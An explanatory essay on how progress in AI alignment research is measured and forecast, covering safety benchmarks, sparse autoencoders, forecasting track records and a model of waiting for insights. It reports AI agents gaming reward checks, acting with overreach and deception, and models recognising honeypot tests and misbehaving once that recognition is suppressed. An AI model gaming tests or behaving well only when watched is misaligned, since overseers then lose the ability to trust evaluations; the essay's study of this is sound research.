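# Predicting progress in AI alignment research and detecting unproductive directions

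## What counts as progress in alignment research, and why is it hard to measure?

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. It covers both the chatbots and software agents that people use now and more capable future systems, whose behaviour nobody can yet examine. AI companies, universities, nonprofit groups and a few government institutes do this research.

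Some alignment researchers develop training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones those people prefer. Others work on oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge, usually with the help of other AI systems. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs. Theorists use mathematics and argument to study what it would mean for a system to have the right goals and when training might produce the wrong ones.

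### Four meanings of progress

People who say alignment research is advancing can mean that the field produces more research, that AI systems score better on some measure, that researchers have solved part of the problem, or that future AI systems will be less dangerous than they would otherwise have been.

Research output is the easiest thing to count. *AI safety and timelines*, a 2022 essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, put the number of AI safety papers at 560 for the year to mid-January 2022 and warned readers not to mistake that number for progress. The count misses unpublished work and depends on search terms that change over the years. It would also rise just as fast if none of the papers were useful. Funding and staff numbers have the same defect, since they measure what goes into a field.

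Scores usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for marking the answers. Anyone can use a benchmark to compare two models or follow one company's models over time. Progress is hard to measure mostly because a score may not reflect the property the benchmark is named after.

Solved subproblems are rarer. One candidate is the refusal of plainly harmful requests that a user makes in a single message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports safety tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, states that the model responded harmlessly to 99.29% of such requests and wrongly refused only 0.02% of innocent requests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic regards these tests as nearly saturated, meaning that they leave almost no room for improvement. But the subproblem is solved only under this narrow definition, and attackers can disguise harmful requests or spread them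 over several messages.

Alignment research aims to lower the risk from future systems, which nobody can observe yet. Some harms from current systems can be observed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. But such a count depends on how many agents are running and how closely people watch them, and it covers only today's systems. A better model is also not necessarily less dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 is more coherent and knows more than GPT-2, yet one may judge it worse on safety because it can help with weapon designs that GPT-2 could not. A research group can therefore count its papers and plot its scores, but it can only argue that these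 reflect lower risk.

### Sparse autoencoders, probes and baselines

The most discussed example of a gap between what alignment researchers measure and what they want comes from interpretability. When a language model reads text, its internal activity at any point is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single idea. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on these lists. It represents each list as a mixture of a few "features" from a very large set, then uses them to rebuild the original list as exactly as it can. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. They name a feature after the passages that activate it most strongly. For example, two features Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are labeled "Fake or suspicious content" and "Rationalism and AI safety".

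A linear probe is much simpler. Researchers collect examples with and without a chosen property (such as true and false statements), record the network's activity on each example as a list of numbers, and fit a weighted sum of those numbers that separates the two groups.

The probe's output can be checked against ground truth, meaning known correct answers, because someone labelled the examples beforehand. The SAE has no ground truth because no list exists of the concepts that a network really uses. Researchers have therefore judged SAEs largely by how exactly they rebuild the original activity and how few features they need to do it. Both figures can improve for years without anyone learning whether the features are the right ones. One solution is to give the SAE a task with known answers and compare it with a baseline, the simpler or less compute-intensive method that a new method must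 beat to be worth using. A linear probe often serves as that baseline, and SAEs have often performed poorly in the comparison.

A missing baseline can make a poor result look respectable. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and to mark the unsafe ones. Its headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, worked out the score of a program that answers "unsafe" every time. Its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share π of records that really are unsafe, so

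F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. On balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, the program scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

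### Benchmarks that follow general capability

A more pervasive fault is that a safety benchmark may measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested for this fault using dozens of language and vision models. Ren and colleagues collected scores for 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, put them on a common scale, and extracted the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models. This component accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position along it served as its capabilities score. They then computed the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with safety results arranged so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations under 40%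 as low.

| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of answers to people | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Material for oversight experiments | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Resistance to human-written "jailbreak" prompts | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
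| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability, so a company could raise them by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". Whether a measure tracks capability could depend on the choice of formula alone. For example, calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of it is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. The root-mean-square calibration error leaves out the second term, and its correlation with accuracy was 20.1%.

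Ren and colleagues argue that if scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capability, the property it measures will improve with scale anyway, so effort should go to problems that scaling leaves alone or makes worse. That is sound advice about where to work, but a high correlation does not show that a particular training method achieved nothing, because researchers can test the method on a single model while holding capability fixed. Ren and colleagues grant this, but they expect researchers to abandon such a norm under pressure to report better numbers. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. They also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for research, but their evidence does not support so broad a claim, since correlations among the chat models of 2024 cannot settle questions about far more capable systems. The study also left out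 interpretability because the field lacked well-established benchmarks.

Later work has confirmed part of this and added a second problem. Desai, Truong and colleagues (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for analysis. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. Benchmarks with the same safety label also often ranked the models differently, and many correlations were close to zero or negative for refusal, the detection of unsafe content and bias. A shared scoring method (multiple choice, exact match, or a language model as judge) predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues do not conclude from the weak agreement that the benchmarks are badly built, since "safety" may be several properties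 under one name. It is harder to excuse their finding that the accuracy score of BBQ, a well-known bias test, correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. That score is often the only bias measure that companies report when they release a model.

Benchmarks for AI agents show a similar spread. When Wang and colleagues ranked 18 models on three of them, the small model Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's main score does not distinguish between refusing a task and trying but failing, so a model can score as safe because it is incompetent. Improvements in safety can still be real. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safe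 behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than growth in general capability would predict.

### When the model recognises the test

A measure can also fail because a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Anthropic gave models 100 "honeypot" prompts, which are invented situations that offer a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against themselves while nobody is looking. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaved in none. But more than 80% of Sonnet 4.5's responses included a remark that the situation looked like a test, so the drop to zero may not mean that the subproblem is solved.

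To find out how much the model's recognition of tests mattered, Anthropic researchers suppressed it by changing the model's internal activity. They picked fourteen patterns of activity that seemed to go with suspecting a test. Ten were SAE features. The other four came from a method that needs less compute, which subtracts the activity on one sentence ("The following is a real scenario") from the activity on its opposite. The researchers pushed the model's activity away from each pattern, one at a time, and reran the honeypots. All fourteen interventions made the model voice its suspicion less often. Some also brought misconduct back, at a rate of 8–9% for the most effective and 0–5% for most. Pushing equally hard against ten randomly chosen features produced no misconduct, which is evidence that the effect wasn't simply due to the strength of the disturbance.

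The 8% figure is the highest rate across fourteen interventions on one test, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves. On a second test, about sabotage of research, the interventions raised the rate from zero to a few percent, whereas Claude Sonnet 4's rate had exceeded 40%. On a third, about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. The interventions may also have impaired the model's reasoning, or suppressed ethical considerations along with suspicion, and Anthropic could not rule out either. Anthropic thinks the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test and partly because it had really improved. The evidence fits that interpretation well, though the original 0% result could not have distinguished between the two causes.

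Later models have had the same problem. Anthropic declined to publish full results from a related set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because that model had also recognised them as tests. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs mentioned the possibility of being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models, and that its internal activity appeared largely to distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

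### A current measure: cheating by AI agents

On 1 December the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a self-funded public set of 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a flaw in the automatic check. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rate of reward hacking across 25 scenarios was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

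Differences of that size are informative because they concern what agents do rather than what they know, and a business choosing an agent could reasonably act on them. They also show that current models need not cheat heavily. The absolute rates, however, depend on which situations are tested. A rate of 0.8% must come from many runs of the same 25 situations, since one cheat in 25 single attempts would already be 4%. CheatBench, a rival measure from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives different figures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate there, at 11%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the second-lowest, at 39%. In Gray Swan's ranking, OpenAI's models fill the first four places. This difference doesn't make either ranking wrong, because a model's cheating rate is defined only once someone specifies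 the tasks and what counts as cheating.

Inferring future risk from these numbers is harder still. Gray Swan argues that a model which cheats when little is at stake "points to larger problems in settings where the stakes are higher", as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. This warning is plausible, but it does not imply that a model with a low rate of cheating will behave well when much is at stake, and the Sonnet 4.5 episode gives a reason to doubt that it will. Cheating also distorts measurements of capability, because a model that exploits a test can appear to have a skill it lacks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability tests.

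### A field without an agreed standard of success

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described a similar condition in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, a past achievement that serves as their model for which problems matter, which methods are legitimate and what a solution looks like. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each start from their own foundations and collect facts that the others consider irrelevant. One of Kuhn's examples is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were nearly as many theories as experimenters. At that stage, able people work hard but cannot agree on whether the field as a whole is advancing.

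Many alignment researchers describe the field as pre-paradigmatic, and their disagreements support that description. Ren and colleagues want to define safety research by properties that can be measured separately from capability. Some theorists hold that only a basic scientific understanding of intelligence would solve the problem, and that most current work does not even attempt it. Others expect no complete solution but think that many partial measures can greatly reduce the risk. One group may therefore count a result as progress when another does not. Kuhn's idea of a pre-paradigmatic field fits alignment research imperfectly, because he was writing about sciences that explain nature, whereas alignment research is partly engineering, where a safeguard can work before anyone agrees on why.

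Without a shared standard of progress, it is hard to tell an unproductive research direction from a run of failed experiments. A research direction is a series of projects that share a method or hypothesis. A failed experiment is a single test with an unexpected result, and it can still be very useful. For example, Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02, which showed them how easily small samples mislead.

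A research direction is unproductive when pursuing it further is unlikely to help with the problem it was meant to solve, even if nearly all of its experiments succeed and it still yields papers. For example, each new SAE design may reconstruct a network's activity more accurately than the last without helping to establish whether the features match the concepts the network uses. A direction that is unproductive for one purpose can still be useful for another. SAE features helped Anthropic notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was recognising its tests, and they are useful for this whether or not SAEs ever give a complete account of a network.

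## How accurate have forecasts of alignment research been?

Scoring a forecast requires a stated probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding what happened. Few forecasts about alignment research have all three, and those that do mostly concern small matters, such as what a forthcoming paper will contain or how high a benchmark score will be in a year. Forecasters have also estimated the probability that someone will solve alignment before very capable AI arrives, but it is much harder to say what would make those forecasts right or wrong.

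### Ten predictions about an interpretability paper

One small but complete example is the set of ten predictions that Stephen Casper published on 5 May 2024 about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Casper, an AI researcher, had long complained that interpretability tools rarely prove useful in practice. Anthropic's paper came out later that month. A user of the prediction market site Manifold then copied the predictions into a market called *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. The table paraphrases the predictions. Its last column is the squared difference between Casper's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

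| | Anthropic's paper will… | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| 2 | turn hand-picked features up or down and watch the effect | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 3 | give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| 4 | fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat standard low-cost methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
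| 5 | show that a model run through its SAE loses abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| 6 | find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| 7 | find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| 8 | use an SAE to detect anomalies without any examples of them | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| 9 | train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
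| 10 | make arbitrary edits to a model, not ones chosen because they looked easy | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.2226 and average about 0.022, which is Casper's Brier score. Perfect forecasts would have scored 0, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Casper himself used a different measure. He gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it did not do, where p was his probability. The total is simply the number of successes minus the number he expected:

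3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations. This measure rates the paper but is a poor guide to the forecaster's accuracy. Someone who gave all ten events a 30% chance would have scored exactly 0 on it without any idea of which three would happen, and would have had a Brier score of 0.21. The shortfall is also weak evidence against the paper. If the ten events were independent and Casper's probabilities were correct, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of about 1.02, which is larger than the shortfall of 0.74.

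Casper got a good Brier score in large part by distinguishing routine results from new ones. He pointed out that interpretability researchers had already done the things he rated at 80% or more, while the rest would mostly have required SAEs to compete with other methods. A forecaster who assumed that Anthropic would do everything on the list that the field had done before, and nothing else, would have got a perfect score. Casper's probabilities for the seven harder items add up to exactly one expected success. None happened, but there was about a one in three chance of that even if his probabilities were right. His record shows that a well-informed critic could tell routine results from new ones a couple of weeks ahead, but it is far too short to show whether events he rates at 20% happen a fifth of the time.

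He also graded his own predictions. Anthropic had found features related to harmful behaviour, which Casper counted as demonstrating a useful type of task but not as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, because Anthropic had not shown that its approach could compete with others. That was reasonable, but a more lenient judge would have counted four successes, changing −0.74 to +0.26 and more than tripling the Brier score, to 0.072.

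The Manifold market, which gave researchers a year, would resolve Yes if public evidence showed that they had achieved at least eight of the ten goals by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Three were already done, so this required five of the seven harder goals. At one point before the deadline Manifold showed a 16% chance of Yes. The market's creator presumed that nobody had reached the threshold, gave traders a few days to argue otherwise, and resolved it No on 2 June 2025. That was a sensible way to settle it given the high threshold, but researchers could have achieved up to four of the harder goals and the market would still have resolved No. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) provided more specific evidence. It found that using SAEs to detect concepts in a model's activity gave no consistent gain over simple baselines.

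Later in 2024 Casper made eight new predictions about what the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI would achieve in fair comparisons with other methods. His probabilities implied that it would achieve 1.65 of the eight on average. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that a team with one good result on the list would probably publish it without waiting for a second, so the forecast depended on how researchers divided their results into papers. He recommended predicting what would happen by a fixed date instead, and Casper accepted that he had a point.

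### Benchmark scores a year ahead

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, organised a larger test. In August 2021 he offered prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind for predicting the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Three benchmarks measured capability. The fourth measured adversarial robustness, meaning how often an image classifier still gives the right answer after an attacker makes small changes to the picture.

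| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | School, college and professional exams | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognising altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that the only safety-related benchmark was also the only one on which progress fell short of the forecast. Safety research may tend to progress more slowly than forecasters expect, but this result is very weak evidence of that. The robustness result was less than four points below the forecast and inside the forecasters' 90% interval, whereas the MATH and MMLU results were both outside theirs. With a single safety benchmark, the direction of the error could easily be due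 to chance. The task is also remote from alignment as most researchers now understand it, since we can learn hardly anything about whether a language model pursues its users' goals from how well a classifier resists altered photographs.

The MATH result shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on the date. The record was about 7% until the day the forecasts came due, when Google released a model called Minerva that scored 50.3%. If Google had waited until 1 July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the timing doesn't fully explain the error. Steinhardt had separately paid an experienced forecasting group about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and Minerva reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early.

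Forecasts improved once people had seen the first results. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU by June 2023. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts he had registered a year earlier, close to the middle of his predicted ranges. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again put far too little probability on a high MMLU score. Steinhardt also reviewed his reasoning and found that he had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. His second review covered only MATH and MMLU, so it doesn't affect the finding about robustness.

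By 2025, one-year forecasts of capability benchmarks were often close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning tasks where 1 is the level of human experts, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecasts were too high on one coding benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low on a test of computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). Their largest miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where they predicted 62% and the best model reached 82%. Many had assumed AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on such a test.

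That last mistake is relevant to alignment, because a forecast of a published score is partly a forecast of what companies will choose to publish. But none of these five benchmarks measures progress in alignment. Forecasters might do well if they applied the same methods to safety benchmarks, but Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked general capability. An accurate forecast of one of those scores would mostly show that the forecaster understood how fast capabilities were improving.

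### Risk levels and numbers of papers

The same survey included some questions closer to safety. OpenAI's 2023 framework for dangerous capabilities rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity and a 65% chance of the same rise in model autonomy. Both happened. A rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also happened, although the median respondent had given it only 30%. The Brier score for these three forecasts is

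(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to say much about the forecasters' skill, but Epoch AI found an instructive reason for the miss. OpenAI's rule for a high rating had two alternative conditions. A model qualified if it could help an expert develop a novel threat, or if it could give someone with basic training meaningful help with creating a known kind of threat. Many respondents argued that novel threats would be hard for a model, which seems to have been correct, but they underestimated how much help models would give to novices.

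The fourth area was persuasion, where the median respondent gave a 40% chance of a rise from medium to high. That forecast can't be checked, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. The question had seemed easy to resolve because it involved a named company, a published scale and a deadline only months away. A forecast that depends on a company's own safety categories can become impossible to resolve if the company changes them.

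The number of papers seems easier to predict than risk ratings, since anyone can count papers afterwards. In April 2022, forecasters on Metaculus expected an average of more than 1,100 AI safety papers a year between 2021 and 2026, at least twice the 560 counted in the year to January 2022. Their forecast for the ten years to 2031 was less than twice their forecast for the first five, which taken literally means they expected the field to shrink. A more likely explanation, suggested in the essay on these forecasts, is that the search terms used for the count will go out of date.

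Resolved questions of this kind give some reason for caution. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, commissioned in 2019. Forecasters predicted too little progress on benchmarks and too many papers in various subfields of machine learning. These errors cancelled out when Prieto pooled all the questions, so the forecasts appeared unbiased overall. About 70% of the forecasts beat one that spread its probability evenly over the possible answers, so they had some value, but their average score was well below that of comparable questions elsewhere on Metaculus.

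Prieto doubts that the errors on paper counts mean much, because the number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a subfield is growing. Even so, the tournament gives reason not to assume that forecasts of research output are accurate just because output is easy to count. Casper did well on a question about output, but he was predicting what kinds of experiment one team would include in one paper, and he knew that team's earlier work.

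Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts were less accurate over longer time horizons. Forecasts made about two years ahead scored no worse than those made less than a year ahead. But this comparison covers only short horizons and questions on which forecasters could extend an existing series of numbers.

### Will anyone solve the problem in time?

The "control problem" is how to keep a very capable AI system safe, whether by giving it the right goals or by other means, such as restricting what it can do. In April 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 10% chance that researchers would solve it before the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median forecast was later 1% among 212 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* The mean was 4.5%, so some forecasters gave probabilities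 much higher than the median.

The question is whether the control problem will be solved before AGI arrives, so the forecast could have fallen from 10% to 1% because AGI seemed closer, even if nobody had changed their mind about alignment research. Forecasts of AGI moved a lot over this period. In April 2022, the median date on Metaculus was 2037. In about September 2024, the list of related questions beside Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* showed April 2028 for weakly general AI and 1% for the control problem question.

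A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the chance of a solution is the same every year and that AGI arrives exactly on the median date. A 10% chance over the 15 years from 2022 to 2037 is equivalent to about 0.7% a year. Over the 3.6 years from September 2024 to April 2028, the same annual chance gives

1 − 0.9^(3.6/15) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5%. On these assumptions, earlier AGI alone would explain most of the fall. Real forecasters did not reason so mechanically, and some of them may well have become more pessimistic about alignment too, but the two numbers cannot tell us how many.

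The question's rules also make Yes less likely than its title suggests. Weak AGI means a single system that passes four tests, including a Turing test and the math section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam. A solution that arrived after such a system but before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would count as No. Forecasters in 2022 thought superintelligence would probably follow weak AGI within six months, so this rule may have seemed unimportant to them. If it takes several years instead, researchers could solve the problem in time to prevent the disaster people fear, and the question would still resolve No.

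The earlier forecast implies a 90% chance of No and the later one 99%, so even a clear No would favour the later forecast by a factor of only 1.1. Testing whether forecasters who say 1% should say 10% would require dozens of similar questions, and the control problem is only one.

AI companies have set themselves deadlines for alignment research. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team that would try to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI called the goal very ambitious and did not guarantee success. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. This did not rule out meeting the goal, since other people at OpenAI continued to work on alignment, but it was very likely a setback.

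OpenAI never gave a probability, so its announcement has no Brier score. Companies also set targets to recruit staff and direct effort, and a target can be useful even when the company expects to miss it. On the Metaculus question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment*, 218 outside forecasters put the chance of such an announcement by 30 June 2027 at 1%.

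Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a narrower target in an April 2025 essay, writing that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027. It is unclear whether this means the start or the end of 2027. Checking whether a method detects most problems is harder than settling the date, because it requires knowing how many problems there are, and nobody has a complete list for any large model. Researchers could plant known faults in a model and count how many a method finds, although the method might do worse on faults that arise by themselves.

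Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrate the difficulty. SAE features helped to show that the model was recognising its tests, which is the kind of problem that interpretability should detect, but the experiment did not show how many other problems the researchers had missed. People could cite this work either as progress towards Amodei's goal or as evidence that the goal is still far away.

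### Why "solved" is so hard to define

Forecasts of when a large scientific problem will be solved are sometimes useful. Near the end of 2020, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance that AI would achieve something like a solution to protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, before 2031. That is about 15% a year if the chance is the same each year. Google DeepMind then announced the results of its AlphaFold system, and the forecast jumped to 99%. The date surprised forecasters, but they could recognise the solution because laboratories had measured the shapes of real proteins and anyone could compare AlphaFold's predictions with them.

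Alignment has no such measurements for the systems that matter most. A method that works on today's models may fail on a more capable one, and researchers cannot test it on a system that doesn't exist yet. Waiting until the system exists would only partly solve this, because a superintelligent system that behaved well for a year might have the goals its developers intended, or might be behaving well only because it recognised that they were still watching. No fixed period of good behaviour would prove that a supposed solution had worked, although bad behaviour could show that it had failed.

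Question writers have to replace "solved" with something they can observe, and each replacement changes the question. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would announce a solution, which is easy to resolve. But OpenAI could announce a solution that does not work or decline to announce one that does, and a solution from another laboratory would not count. In 2023 OpenAI proposed a stricter standard, which included convincing the machine learning and safety communities that it had solved the problem.

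Convincing the experts is a better test than an announcement, but it assumes that they agree on what they are looking for, and alignment researchers do not. In a survey, researchers who want a basic theory of intelligence could still answer No long after those who hope only for partial measures were satisfied. The result would then depend on whom the organisers invited, and a question writer would have to choose the panel years before anyone knew which group was right. A related Metaculus question, on whether alignment experts consider alignment techniques sufficient, is at least openly about their opinion.

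*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, marks some questions as possibly unresolvable and suggests that a "resolution council" could settle many others by giving its best judgement where no other source would provide an answer. This works well for a quantity such as the amount of computing power in the largest training run, because the council could investigate and come closer to the truth than a forecaster could years earlier. It works less well for risk. One question is how much danger of extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's, and the list notes that a council would not necessarily know more about this than the forecasters do. The same objection applies to a council on alignment, since its verdict would be just another forecast if its members had no decisive test.

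Waiting for the final outcome avoids the need for judges, but the answer comes too late to help with planning. For example, Metaculus has a question on whether the world will be good after superintelligence is created. In April 2022, forecasters gave a 41% chance that it would not be. If nobody builds superintelligence, the question stays open until 2300.

This leaves narrower questions, which forecasters can answer and researchers might learn from. Casper's list suggests that these questions need a particular method, a particular task, a baseline for the method to beat, a fixed date instead of "the next paper", and a judge other than the forecaster. Even a stall can be defined this way. *AI safety forecasting questions* suggests that progress on MMLU could count as stalled if the best score improved by less than 2% over four years. Anyone could write the same rule for an alignment benchmark,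 but if scores on that benchmark rise with general capability, they could keep rising for years while alignment research made no progress, and forecasters who predicted "no stall" would still be marked correct.

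## What limits how far ahead alignment progress can be forecast?

Casper predicted much of an interpretability paper's content a couple of weeks ahead, and forecasters came close on several 2025 benchmark scores a year ahead. Planning alignment research requires forecasts that reach much further, to a time when AI systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. How far ahead people can forecast depends largely on what they are forecasting. A benchmark score usually rises through many small improvements, some of which come early and others late, so forecasters can extend the trend. If a problem needs a few rare insights, the date of its solution depends on when each one arrives, and there may be no trend to extend.

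The mixed record of long-range forecasting fits this distinction. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert predictions declined towards chance about five years ahead. It also cites later research in which experts forecast "slow-motion variables" in world politics 25 years ahead and achieved a good Brier score of 0.07.

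But anyone can score well by predicting no change in something that rarely changes. The essay gives the example of a pandemic with a 2% chance of starting each year. The average wait for one is 50 years, and until it starts, forecasters who say 0% will have a better record than those who correctly say 2%. Even after a pandemic starts, their Brier scores may barely differ. Over 50 years with one pandemic, the squared errors add up to 1 for someone who always says 0% and 0.98 for someone who always says 2%. Yearly forecasts of an alignment breakthrough would have the same weakness.

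### A model of waiting for insights

In the arrival-rate model, insights come at random, at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance that none has come after t years is e^(−λt). The mean and standard deviation of the wait are both 1/λ years, so a single wait is very unpredictable. Time already spent waiting makes no difference. If the average wait is two years, researchers who have already waited three should still expect to wait two more.

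Now suppose that a problem needs k insights and that work on each can begin only when the previous one has arrived. The average waits add up, and so do the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) if the waits are independent:

mean = 2k years

variance = 4k, so standard deviation = 2√k years

Five steps averaging two years each take 10 years in total, with a standard deviation of 4.5 years. Splitting the same 10 years into 100 steps averaging 0.1 years each would reduce the standard deviation to one year, which is why progress by small steps is easier to forecast.

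Nobody knows k for alignment. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1, 5 or 20. Its average is 26/3, or about 8.67, so the average time is 17.3 years. The variance has two sources:

random waits: 4 × 8.67 ≈ 34.7

not knowing k: [(2 − 17.3)² + (10 − 17.3)² + (40 − 17.3)²] / 3 ≈ 267.6

The total is 302.2, which gives a standard deviation of 17.4 years. Not knowing k accounts for 267.6/302.2, or about 89%, of the variance.

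| Insights needed | Mean (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Chance of a solution within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 99% |
| 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 56% |
| 20 | 40 | 8.9 | Less than one in a million |
| Unknown: 1, 5 or 20 | 17.3 | 17.4 | 52% |

A forecaster using this model would give a 52% chance of success within ten years, although the chance is close to 52% only if k is 5. The mean is even less informative, because the chance that the solution arrives between 15 and 20 years from now, the period around the mean, is under 4%.

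The 89% depends on the values 1, 5 and 20, which are illustrative. If k were equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6, not knowing it would account for only 12% of the variance. The example represents alignment fairly only if informed people disagree that widely about how much is missing.

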